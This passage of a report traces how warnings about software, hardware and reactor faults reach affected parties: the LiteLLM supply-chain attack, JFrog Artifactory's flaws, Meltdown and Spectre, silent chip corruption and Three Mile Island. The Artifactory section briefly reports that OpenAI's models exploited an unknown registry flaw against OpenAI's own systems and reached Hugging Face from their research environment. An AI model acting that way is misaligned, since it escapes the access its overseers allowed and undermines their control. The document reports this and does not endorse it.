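A public notice works much better when users have installed the faulty package itself. On March 24, 2026, seven months before the LiteLLM attack described earlier, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists exactly those versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, so a tool can check a machine for them in seconds.

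LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said that people who had downloaded the official ready-made image were safe because it pinned its components to specific versions. Anyone who had installed the latest version from PyPI that day was at risk, as was anyone whose other software had installed LiteLLM automatically. The update told affected users to treat every password and key on the machine as stolen. LiteLLM's developers later published checksums for the releases they had verified, so that users could confirm their copies were clean, and released a new version on March 30.

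LiteLLM's makers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code and that attackers had already compromised. On March 23, the day before the LiteLLM attack, an engineer in a public mailing list discussion of Trivy warned that the attack on it was still spreading. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, replied to that warning with news of the LiteLLM attack about eleven hours after the first malicious upload. It isn't known whether anyone at LiteLLM saw the warning, or whether there would have been time to replace the stolen credentials.

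Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. The first went up at 10:39 UTC, and LiteLLM's makers say that PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. NHS England Digital, which warned British health organisations, gives an end time of 13:38, about three hours after the upload. Dholakia and Jaff write in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00. As a precaution, LiteLLM's makers say in their notice that everyone who installed the program before 16:00 should check whether they were affected.

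But the notice also includes two user-contributed scripts that search a company's records for the bad versions, and by default they cover records only up to 12:44. The instructions say to adjust the times if the search takes place on another day. An operator who changed only the date would miss more than three hours of the period the notice gives. If the NHS time is right, the packages were still available for almost an hour of that gap.

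### Mercor and its customers

Mercor was one of the companies that installed a malicious version. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the specialists it recruits, says an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30. The access continued for six days after PyPI removed the packages. Deleting a malicious package doesn't stop stolen keys from working, which is why LiteLLM's makers told users to replace them all. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, which is hard to reconcile with those dates unless it means it acted soon after noticing.

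The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy. LiteLLM connects applications to models. A recipient checking whether their own computer was at risk would have looked for the wrong kind of program.

Mercor publicly confirmed the incident on April 1 and said it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a running account of the wider series of attacks, called this the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. If Mercor's estimate is right, thousands of companies had been affected for eight days before the first of them came forward.

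Mercor emailed its specialists in early April and began sending formal notices on June 25, when the investigation was complete. In a statement published that day, Mercor (2026) said it had been in direct and regular contact with customers throughout and had given each one the findings that concerned it. It said the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers do the work on their own platforms. Only the customers can check this account, which is more reassuring than the April reports of exposed project secrets.

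Neither Mercor nor its customers appear to have said when Mercor first told each of them. What they did next is known mainly from the press:

- Meta suspended its work with Mercor. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) attributes this to the magazine WIRED. Claw Times, a news site that also relays WIRED's reporting, adds that contractors on Meta's projects got no direct explanation and couldn't record paid hours until work resumed.
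- OpenAI told WIRED that the breach did not affect its users' data and that it was investigating how its own training data may have been exposed.
- Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment, although The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported an investigation there too.

Mercor said in June that all the leading AI developers had increased their work with it over the previous few months. It did not name them, but if Meta was among them, Meta's suspension of work with Mercor was short.

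Giving each customer only its own findings makes sense, since the data might reveal how competitors train their models. But a customer can't tell from its own findings how badly the others were affected.

### The flaw in JFrog's Artifactory

Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog, is a package registry. It keeps local copies of packages from public sites such as PyPI, so machines without open internet access can still install software. Some customers use JFrog's cloud service, and others run Artifactory on their own servers. OpenAI ran it on its own servers in the research environment from which its models reached Hugging Face in July 2026.

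OpenAI reported more than one flaw to JFrog. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it disclosed the first on July 6, after an outage led its staff to find it. By then it had rebuilt its server and blocked the vulnerable functions. Its models later used a separate, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it had reported this flaw to the product's maker, but it did not name the maker or the product.

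JFrog published fixed versions and thirteen CVEs on July 27. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), from JFrog, said that the company's cloud customers were already protected and that it had told customers with their own servers to upgrade. OpenAI named Artifactory the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported that JFrog had confirmed the fix.

For six days, anyone reading OpenAI's statement knew that some package registry had a serious unrepaired flaw, but not which one. Naming it would have let operators disconnect their servers, but would also have shown attackers where to look. Few companies make package registries, so a determined attacker could have guessed. Six days is still short compared with the ninety that Ollama's makers had before Striga published.

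JFrog claims that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't say which event it means. On July 21 OpenAI was still working with JFrog on a patch, and OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it eventually removed Artifactory from the affected environment. JFrog may be counting from the arrival of one particular report, so its figure isn't a reliable measure of the time between the first warning and a general fix.

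JFrog's list of advisories suggests that some fixes came before the announcement. Four of the thirteen entries affect only versions older than those in the other nine, which means JFrog had already released the repairs. One of the four, CVE-2026-65616, closely matches the flaw that OpenAI reported on July 6. The public list did not include these four fixes until July 27, so customers who had not yet upgraded had no particular reason to hurry.

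Operators also struggled to tell which flaws were urgent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the release notes credited eight CVEs to OpenAI. But it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that neither company had said which of the published flaws the models had used. OpenAI's technical report in August identified one flaw, CVE-2026-66384, which its models had used against OpenAI's own systems from July 9. JFrog did not publish that entry until August 12, when it also published 24 others, and customers who had installed the July release had to upgrade again.

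JFrog listed two Artifactory flaws in the two years before July 27 and 43 in the month or so after. Many of the 43 had probably been in the product for some time. JFrog sees this as evidence that AI models can find flaws before attackers do. That is plausible, but customers have to install the fixes as quickly as the flaws are found.

Government agencies passed the news on more slowly. The Dutch cybersecurity centre's notice, NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), came out on July 31, four days after JFrog's. JFrog released a patch for a later flaw, CVE-2026-82329, on August 28, and The Stack, a technology publication, reported attacks from September 1, four days later. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) is also dated September 1, and the US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the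 next day. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, but a company that ran its own server and waited for a government notice would have heard no earlier than the day the attacks began.

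## Faults in shared processors: who is told, and when

An AI developer can search an open-source program such as vLLM for a fault, but it can't inspect the circuits of the processors it rents, so it learns of a hardware fault only if somebody tells it or it notices that its results are wrong. A design mistake is in every chip sold, and the maker usually learns of it before most customers do. A manufacturing defect is in only a small share of chips, and companies that run very large numbers of chips tend to notice it first.

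### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in speculative execution, a technique most modern processors use to save time. A processor often has to wait for data before it can determine which instruction comes next. In the meantime, it predicts the next instruction and keeps working, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can find those traces by timing how long it takes to read different addresses, because cached data arrives sooner. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory this way, and Spectre let it cause other programs to expose theirs. The flaws were especially serious for cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on the same processor.

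Several groups of researchers discovered the flaws independently. One of them, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017, according to a letter from Google's parent company summarised in Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*. Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes. This time the embargo lasted about seven months, which the companies attributed to the complexity of the flaw and its repair, according to SecurityWeek.

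The companies had planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but outside experts worked out that the patches operating system developers were preparing must be for a serious processor flaw. According to SecurityWeek, the companies therefore published on January 3 instead. An embargo on a hardware flaw is hard to keep once the repair involves open-source software.

### Who learned before January 3

The six lost days mattered most to those who were told last. FreeBSD, a free operating system that many servers run, was notified only in late December, with a target date of January 9. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that when the news broke, FreeBSD couldn't tell its users even roughly when patches would be ready.

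The cloud company DigitalOcean told its customers on January 3 that "the strict embargo placed by Intel" had significantly limited its understanding of the possible effects. The companies that answered Congress said instead that Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting the firms concerned. Both accounts could be true, since a cloud company would normally expect to hear about a processor flaw from the processor's maker, on the maker's terms.

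The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked seven companies to explain the embargo, SecurityWeek reported: Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The last three run much larger clouds than DigitalOcean. In their letter, the committee's leaders expressed concern that companies outside the embargo had been "caught off-guard", according to Fox News. DigitalOcean's customers had reason to share that concern, because a company that rents its processors gets the fix through its cloud provider, and how soon it was safe depended partly on how early that provider had been told.

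US-CERT, the government team that warned companies and the public about security problems, learned of the flaws on January 3, the day they became public. Intel contacted it that day and again two days later. CERT/CC, the coordination centre that later tried to reach SGLang's maintainers, also found out from the public announcement. If CERT/CC had known earlier, it might have noticed that FreeBSD and the smaller cloud providers were missing from the list.

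At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication, according to MeriTalk. None of the companies that replied to the House had told US-CERT. The two accounts are consistent because the House had not written to IBM, whereas the Senate had sent its questions to twelve organisations.

Intel had meanwhile told some of its customers, reportedly including Chinese companies (Nextgov, *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*, 2018). Senator Bill Nelson said that Intel had been notifying customers for seven months before it told the government, which he called "totally unacceptable" (Bay News 9, 2018). The actual period may have been shorter, because seven months was the length of the whole embargo and Intel may have told customers well after it learned of the flaws. Intel had a reason to involve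 large customers in any country, since the fixes had to be tested on real systems. But the senators' concern was reasonable, because a foreign government that learned of the flaws from a company on its territory could have used them against American computers before the American agencies responsible for warnings knew about them.

### What Intel told Congress

In its January 31, 2018 reply to the House, Intel said it had followed standard industry practice, SC Magazine reported. Intel had not informed US-CERT earlier because hackers had not exploited the flaws, according to a Reuters report relayed by AppleInsider. Wccftech reported that Intel did not expect the flaws to harm critical infrastructure.

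The absence of attacks is a poor reason not to tell an agency whose job is to warn people before attacks happen. A more convincing reason would have been that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, though that reason weakens as publication approaches. If Intel had told US-CERT and CERT/CC in December, when FreeBSD heard, the extra risk would have been small, and both could have had advice ready on the day of publication.

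Intel was probably right that it had followed normal practice, but Congress objected to the practice itself. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* quotes a letter that Thune and the House committee's chairman, Greg Walden, sent to CERT/CC later in 2018. They wrote that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risks. The government had experienced the problem itself when some State Department computers suffered fatal crashes after installing the updates, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

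The Senate hearing on July 11 couldn't settle much. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018) lists witnesses from ARM, CERT/CC, a government standards institute and two universities, but none from Intel or Google. The senators could therefore question one of the bodies that had heard about the flaws too late, but not the companies that had decided whom to tell. CyberScoop wrote that they were trying to solve a problem in which enough companies must know about a flaw to repair it, but each one that knows could leak it. Nelson asked what would happen with the next flaw, which the public might not learn about until it was too late.

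### Chips that calculate wrongly

Some defective processors keep running and return wrong results without any error signal, which is called silent data corruption. Software engineers generally assume that a broken processor will crash or stop. The difficulty with these faults is detecting them, and nobody needs an embargo because there is no attacker to keep uninformed.

Facebook, now Meta, had been investigating such faults since 2018. In February 2021, Harish Dixit and colleagues published the company's findings in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, which reports hundreds of faulty processors. One of them was causing files to go missing. Facebook compresses files that nobody is reading, and its software checks that a file's size is greater than zero before decompressing it, according to the company's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021). On the faulty processor,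 core 59 got this calculation wrong, so the software treated files with real contents as empty. The hardware reported no fault, and the problem looked to the engineers like a software bug. Tracing this kind of problem to a chip can take months.

Google's engineers published similar findings a few months later. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild, Rama Govindaraju and others, calls the faulty cores "mercurial" because their errors come and go. A small change to a program can make the errors much more or less frequent. Makers can repair some flaws after a sale by changing the processor's built-in code, but this doesn't always help with these errors. Google's engineers wrote that chip designers, chip sellers and software engineers would need to work together on the problem, and Facebook made a similar appeal to the industry.

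Both companies had found the problem in their own data centres and could have kept their methods as an advantage over competitors. Processors had previously received only a few hours of tests before entering service, and Meta had since been testing them much more intensively, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*. Meta described its testing in another paper, *Detecting Silent Data Corruptions in the Wild*, so other operators could do the same.

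Data-centre operators and hardware makers could work on the problem together through the Open Compute Project, an organisation in which they develop shared designs and standards. In 2025 it published a white paper on silent data corruption in AI, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites. By then Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft had joined Google and Meta in discussing the subject publicly, as had AMD, ARM, Intel and Nvidia.

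### What goes back to the chip makers

Google has since given much more detail. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 per million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the makers' tests missed. The industry expects at most 100 to 500. Around 1,000 per million cause silent corruption, and the rate is no lower in recent generations, although these undergo more testing.

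The rate varied almost sixfold across eleven computing platforms, from 318 to 1,857 per million. Google identifies the platforms only by number, so hardware buyers can't tell from the study which chips are worse.

Most of these defects are found only after the chips are in use. On one widely deployed platform, Google found 12% of the defective machines during several days of testing before deployment. Later tests found another 29%, checks built into important services found 10%, and monitoring of crashes and other suspicious events found the remaining 49%. A smaller operator without such monitoring would probably miss many of its defective chips, and having fewer machines would make it harder to recognise a pattern.

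When Google finds a defective chip, it takes it out of service and the maker usually replaces it. Full diagnosis costs too much to be worthwhile in most cases, so fewer than 10% go back to the maker for detailed analysis. Google gives the following results for those that do:

| Result of the maker's analysis | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| The maker couldn't reproduce the fault | 36% |
| The chip failed tests it had previously passed | 29% |
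| The maker developed a new test for similar defects | 18% |
| The maker knew its tests had a gap but hadn't managed to close it | 10% |
| The chip suffered damage on its way to the maker | 7% |

The new tests are what help other customers, because the maker can use them on every later chip of that type. Eighteen percent of fewer than 10% means that less than 2% of the defective chips led to a new test. That figure somewhat understates the benefit, since one new test can catch many defective chips, and Google tries to send back the chips the maker can learn the most from. Still, the maker learns little from the great majority of defective chips beyond the fact that a customer wanted a replacement.

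The share of faults that makers can't reproduce is high partly because they often can't run a customer's full workload in their own laboratories, for logistical, technical and legal reasons. A chip that fails on that workload may pass every other test. Google also sometimes sends makers several chips from one machine because it can't tell which is faulty. Mitra and colleagues want methods that locate a defect directly from the customer's workload, without special equipment, and give the maker a short sequence of instructions that triggers it.

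The chip makers needed other companies' help to repair Meltdown, so they had to tell at least some of them about the flaw. But a maker can replace a defective chip without telling its other customers. Google gets a working chip, the maker keeps its customer, and neither has an immediate reason to spend months finding out what went wrong. Other buyers may eventually receive better-tested chips, but they won't necessarily learn why the tests changed or whether the chips they already own would pass the new tests.

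### Corruption during AI training

A large training run can use more than 10,000 chips for weeks. The chips constantly combine their results, so an error on one can reach the whole model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, a count that *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) repeats. Meta attributed six of them, or one every nine days, to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini. These figures are from 2024, and Meta's six include only cases where the job stopped and engineers identified the cause, not corruption that let the training continue.

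Google's later figures suggest there may have been more. At 1,000 per million, a group of 16,384 chips would include about 16 that cause silent corruption, unless earlier tests had removed them. Mitra and colleagues also checked training work on AI chips they knew were defective. They found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one per chip every six and a half weeks. Sixteen such chips would together produce about one every three days. This comparison is rough because Google didn't measure Meta's GPUs, but it's at least compatible with most errors passing unnoticed.

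In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues examined how such errors affect a model. A cloud platform lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that makes healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

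On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong on average, while three others showed no errors in the same test. The errors often came in bursts. One machine ran correctly for the first 450 steps of a training run before its model began to drift from the one trained on a healthy machine.

The usual way to spot trouble in training is to watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its data. In the experiments that trained models from scratch, the loss on all the faulty machines was practically the same as on the healthy one, even though the models ended up with different weights. Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse, and when the researchers trained an existing model further on several question-answering tasks, most of the results from the faulty machines were about as good as those from the healthy one. But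 on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end, and the finished model got every question in one test wrong, while the model from the healthy machine got 91% right.

Each model was trained entirely on one faulty machine, so the effects were probably more visible than they would be in a large run. The cloud platform tests a machine when a customer returns it, and some of the 15 were healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training. If such a machine fails its test after a customer's job has ended normally, the platform learns that the customer's finished model may contain errors. Ma and colleagues mention that the platform signals customers about hardware problems during use, but they don't describe any notice to the previous user of a machine that fails afterwards. The proposed rule that testing companies should notify every customer who used a faulty setup would make as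 much sense here.

Customers also alert providers to faulty processors. *ITHICA* (2026) describes a pool of more than 3,000 servers that Google has withdrawn for testing because they behaved suspiciously, though not all of them turn out to be defective. The servers use at least ten processor designs from two makers. Google identifies them partly through customers' complaints about corrupted data, so a customer who reports strange results may be protecting the next user of the same machine.

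In several 2026 studies, researchers tested ways to limit the damage without waiting for better chips. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, watch for suspicious changes to a model and repeat the latest training step when they find one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors are especially likely to have lasting effects when they occur in the part of a model that determines which earlier words it attends to. They repeat those calculations as a check, which together with their other protections adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. If the methods work at scale, a developer could protect itself even if nobody warned it about a bad chip. So far the researchers have tried them only on models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones.

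Xia and colleagues had to introduce artificial errors, since few researchers can borrow defective machines as Ma and colleagues did. Artificial errors are hard to make realistic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated faults inside a GPU for more than three million hours of computing time and found that errors affecting a single bit were a minority, so a study that flips one bit at a time could mislead. The companies with the most defective chips could help by making more of them available to researchers.

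Developers face some of these problems again whenever they adopt another maker's chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's account of training on AMD's MI350X, lists silent corruption among the new failures Meta's engineers had to resolve. The rate of failed training jobs has since fallen by more than half from its peak. Other buyers of the MI350X will benefit if Meta's findings led AMD to change the chip's software or its tests.

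### The fault in Google's compiler

The compiler fault that Anthropic found in 2025 also produced wrong results without an error message, but any user of the same tools could have been running the faulty software. That made it closer to Meltdown than to a defective chip, except that a customer discovered it.

Anthropic had three separate faults at the time, and only the compiler fault came from a supplier. One of the others sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at the start and 16% in the worst hour. The other, a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Because the three faults overlapped, users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. The compiler fault was also hard to pin down by itself, because it could disappear when engineers changed unrelated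 code or turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic sent Google's compiler engineers a short program that reproduced the error on a TPU and gave the right answer on an ordinary processor. This let them study the fault without access to Claude, solving much the same problem that chip makers have with returned chips. By the time Anthropic published its account on September 17, it was working with the engineers on a repair.

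Anthropic named the faulty routine, which is available to anyone through JAX, a public programming library, and reported that the exact version was no longer too slow to use. Other TPU users could therefore switch to the exact version that day without waiting for Google to fix the compiler. The details carried little risk of helping attackers, so there was little to gain from keeping them secret until the fix was ready.

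The account was also useful because it described a problem that Google might never have announced. The compiler's normal behaviour had caused the disappearing tokens that Anthropic saw in December 2024. One of the compiler's settings, which is on by default, lets it do some calculations at higher precision than the programmer specified. From Google's point of view there was nothing to repair, but other developers whose code compared results from different stages of a calculation could have the same problem.

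Anthropic confirmed that the faulty routine had affected its Haiku 3.5 model and thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. People who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services did not encounter it. Anthropic had no way of knowing how many other companies used the routine, or whether their models had the sizes and settings that triggered the fault. Google was better placed to find out, at least for programs running in its own data centres.

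Those companies might not have noticed anything wrong. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic depended on user complaints to detect it. A developer with fewer users could easily have concluded that its model wasn't very good.

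## Reactors of one make: the warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, could have warned its customers much more easily than Google, which would have had to work out whose programs used the faulty routine in its compiler. Early in 1979, only six American utilities were running Babcock & Wilcox reactors, nine in all. Thirteen months before the accident of March 28, 1979, a senior engineer at the company wrote that operators needed more precise instructions for a certain kind of leak. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that this warning could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it.

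The warning was an internal memorandum that would probably never have become public without an accident. The Kemeny Commission questioned the people involved under oath and reported in October 1979. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led a second inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, and reported in January 1980. Together, the inquiries established who had read the memorandum and what most of them had done about it.

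### Why the gauge rose while the reactor lost water

In this kind of reactor, pumps drive water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid far above its normal boiling point. The pressuriser, a tall tank attached to the circuit, holds water with steam above it and is normally the only part of the circuit that contains steam. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens to release some steam, then closes again. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can stop the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve.

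The operators had no gauge for the water in the core. They watched the level in the pressuriser instead and took a high level to mean that the rest of the circuit was full, which is normally true. But if the relief valve sticks open, the pressure keeps falling, which lowers the boiling point of water. Water in the core and the pipes starts turning to steam, which takes up far more room and pushes the remaining water up into the pressuriser. The gauge then rises while the reactor is losing water through the valve.

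When the pressure drops, emergency pumps start automatically and can replace the lost water. But operators had learned not to let the pressuriser fill completely, which they called "going solid". A full pressuriser has no steam cushion, so a small change in the water's volume can make the pressure jump enough to damage the pipes. An operator who saw the level rising would therefore cut back the pumps, which was the worst thing to do if the relief valve was stuck open. Babcock & Wilcox's training simulator couldn't show the level rising while the pressure fell, so operators couldn't practise responding to it.

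This sequence occurred on September 24, 1977, at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. The relief valve stuck open, the emergency pumps started, and the operators stopped them when they saw the water level rise. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve.

Nothing was damaged, mainly because there was little heat to remove. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor stops, and the amount depends on how long the reactor has been running and at what power. Davis-Besse was new and was running at 9% of full power.

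### Two memoranda and an unanswered question

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, went to Davis-Besse to find out what had happened. In October 1977, during another incident at the plant, an operator kept the emergency pumps from starting at all. On November 1, Kelly wrote to seven colleagues to ask what guidance, if any, the company should give its customers about when to stop the pumps. He proposed that operators leave them on until both the pressure and the level were rising.

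The only reply he got was from Frank Walters, another engineer, who thought the operators had responded correctly given their training. That training assumed the pressure and the level would move in the same direction during a leak. Walters was right about the training, but Davis-Besse had just shown that its assumption was wrong.

Bert Dunn, who managed the group that analysed emergency cooling, had received Kelly's memorandum. On February 9, 1978, he wrote to the manager of licensing that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. He asked for prompt action. A week later, after discussions with the customer service staff, he sent a revised rule that let operators stop the pumps once the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. The rule works whatever the level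 gauge shows, because it is a direct test for boiling.

Customer service would have had to send the rule to the plants. Donald Hallman, the manager responsible, was worried that pumps left running would fill the pressuriser. On August 3, almost six months after Dunn's first memorandum, he asked Bruce Karrasch, whose department coordinated the engineering groups, whether the pressure would jump before the relief valves opened and what the surge of water would do to the pipes behind them. Hallman added that, because of these questions, he had not told the plants to change anything, although he recognised that the existing policy might uncover the core. Karrasch gave him no written answer before the accident.

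Hallman's questions were reasonable, but water surging through a relief valve might damage some piping, while an uncovered core can melt. He could have sent the plants Dunn's rule with a note about the open questions, and the plants could have raised their own objections. Irregular passed on Anthropic's warning within two days, long before it understood everything that had gone wrong.

On April 5, 1979, eight days after the accident, the NRC ordered utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep the emergency pumps running for a minimum time and until the water was at least 50°F below boiling. Dunn had proposed essentially the same rule fourteen months earlier.

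### What people outside the company knew

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), reached a similar conclusion by calculation. TVA, a public utility, had ordered Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Michelson found that in a very small leak the pressuriser level could rise while the reactor lost water, and he doubted that operators would understand what they were seeing. TVA sent his report to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. According to the President's Commission, the company took nine months to respond and never told its other customers about the concern.

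By the spring of 1978, the company therefore had two analyses, one based on a real incident and one on theory. Michelson's analysis should have helped settle whether Davis-Besse was a freak event. He also gave an early version to a member of the NRC's outside advisory committee, and a copy reached the NRC's staff.

In January 1978 an NRC official also signed a note, prepared by a colleague, warning that a misleading pressuriser level could cause operators to shut off the pumps too soon. The note went to the people who reviewed new plant designs, who could use it to ask better questions of companies that wanted to build reactors, but nobody sent it to the utilities already running them.

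The NRC had also looked into the Davis-Besse incident. The utility, Toledo Edison, reported it as the rules required, but described the operators' actions as timely and proper. A relay was missing from the relief valve's controls, so the valve opened and closed several times in quick succession and then stuck. The missing relay was a specific fault to repair at one plant, and it got much more attention than the operators' decision to stop the pumps.

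James Creswell, an NRC inspector in the Midwest, asked his superiors for more than a year to look harder at operators' responses at Davis-Besse, with little success. He eventually bypassed them and met with two of the NRC's five commissioners on March 22, 1979.

### Six days later

Three Mile Island's second reactor was running at 97% of full power at four in the morning on March 28 when the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. The cause was probably a fault in the condensate polishers, which clean that water and had been causing problems for 18 months. Pressure in the reactor rose, and the relief valve opened but then failed to close.

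The operators had two ways of noticing this, but earlier faults had made both unreliable. After the same valve stuck open a year before, the utility installed a light in the control room, but the light showed only whether a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether it had closed. The other sign was a high temperature in the pipe behind the valve. The plant's procedures required operators to close the block valve if that temperature went above 130°F, but it had been well above that for weeks and nobody had closed the block valve, so a hot pipe looked normal to the operators.

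The emergency pumps came on, the level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut the pumps back within minutes. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. Engineers who opened the reactor years later found that about half the core had melted.

The President's Commission counted nine earlier cases of relief valves sticking open at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The company had not told its customers about them or emphasized them in its training. Each incident was harmless, but nine at so few plants should have led the company to expect that operators would face a stuck valve again.

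### Would a better system have got it through?

The Kemeny Commission reported that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks" at Babcock & Wilcox, but responsibility for it was not entirely missing. Hallman's section had the job of writing to customers, and he knew that the decision to send the rule was waiting on him. However, nobody had to decide between Dunn and Hallman by a certain date. Dunn could write to licensing, licensing could leave the matter with customer service, and customer service could refer it to Karrasch's department, and none of them would have broken a rule by waiting.

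The news probably did reach someone senior enough to settle the argument. Dunn said in a deposition in the NRC's files that he had discussed the issue with Don Roy, who was in charge of engineering. He believed they had spoken even before Kelly's memorandum. If he remembered correctly, Roy had heard about the problem within weeks of Davis-Besse.

Another explanation is that the Davis-Besse incident had ended safely. This seems to have mattered more to the people who had to act on Kelly's and Dunn's warnings than to Kelly and Dunn themselves, who both understood that a reactor at higher power might have fared much worse. Hallman could let six months go by because no plant was in trouble. The safe outcome also made it easier for Toledo Edison to conclude that its operators had done well, and a reader at another utility would have found nothing to worry about in its report.

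This sort of silence was already against the law. In 1977 the NRC had issued a rule, 10 CFR Part 21, that requires suppliers of nuclear equipment and services to report serious defects. A company had two days to tell the NRC once a director or responsible officer had information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard.

The rule was poorly suited to Dunn's warning. A defect had to involve a "deviation", meaning a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents, and missing advice about a pump was not obviously such a departure. The deadline started only when the news reached a director or officer, so a memorandum could circulate among middle managers indefinitely without triggering it. The rule also covered only "basic components", those essential to safety, and the utility had not classified the relief valve as safety-related.

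The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) nevertheless found that Babcock & Wilcox had not fully complied. It quoted the part of the rule that requires a company to have procedures for either evaluating a deviation itself or telling the customer, so that the customer can evaluate it. A supplier that chose to evaluate a problem could do so without telling its customers, and the rule then set no time limit. In 1991 the NRC added a limit of 60 days, after which the company must at least file an interim report.

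Babcock & Wilcox denied every allegation but paid the full $100,000 penalty, because a hearing would be expensive and take up the time of important staff (Guilbert, 1980, *Babcock & Wilcox Reply to NRC Notice of Noncompliance*). The NRC acknowledged the payment and told the company that its revised reporting procedures were better but still needed changes. Since there was no hearing, nobody ruled on whether Part 21 had required the company to pass on Dunn's warning.

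A Part 21 report probably would not have helped much. It would have gone to the NRC, which already knew about the incident and had both Michelson's analysis and its own staff's note. The President's Commission found that the NRC, like the company, had disregarded earlier warnings. The owners of Three Mile Island later demanded $4 billion from the NRC for not telling them about Davis-Besse, according to *TMI Lessons* by Devanney, a severe critic of nuclear regulation. The NRC rejected the claim, and in 1984 a federal appeals court held that the law did not allow suits against the government over this kind of decision. The owners had also sued Babcock & Wilcox for about the same amount, and settled in 1983 for $37 million in discounts on future work.

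The utility might not have made good use of a warning anyway. At Three Mile Island, reports of trouble at other plants went first to technical analysts who had no nuclear background and no instructions on what to look for. The analysts sometimes took months to forward a summary, and the man who reviewed summaries in the training department often did not read them for several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The utility had also misunderstood a 1978 Babcock & Wilcox analysis of small leaks and had written the mistake into its emergency procedure.

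But this argument applies to routine reports. Dunn wanted the reactor's designer to issue a specific instruction about when to turn off a pump. It would have had a much better chance of reaching the control room than a summary of an incident in Ohio, particularly if the designer had telephoned and asked for confirmation. The Kemeny Commission was therefore probably right that the warning could have prevented the accident, though it's less certain that a letter alone would have been enough.

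### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

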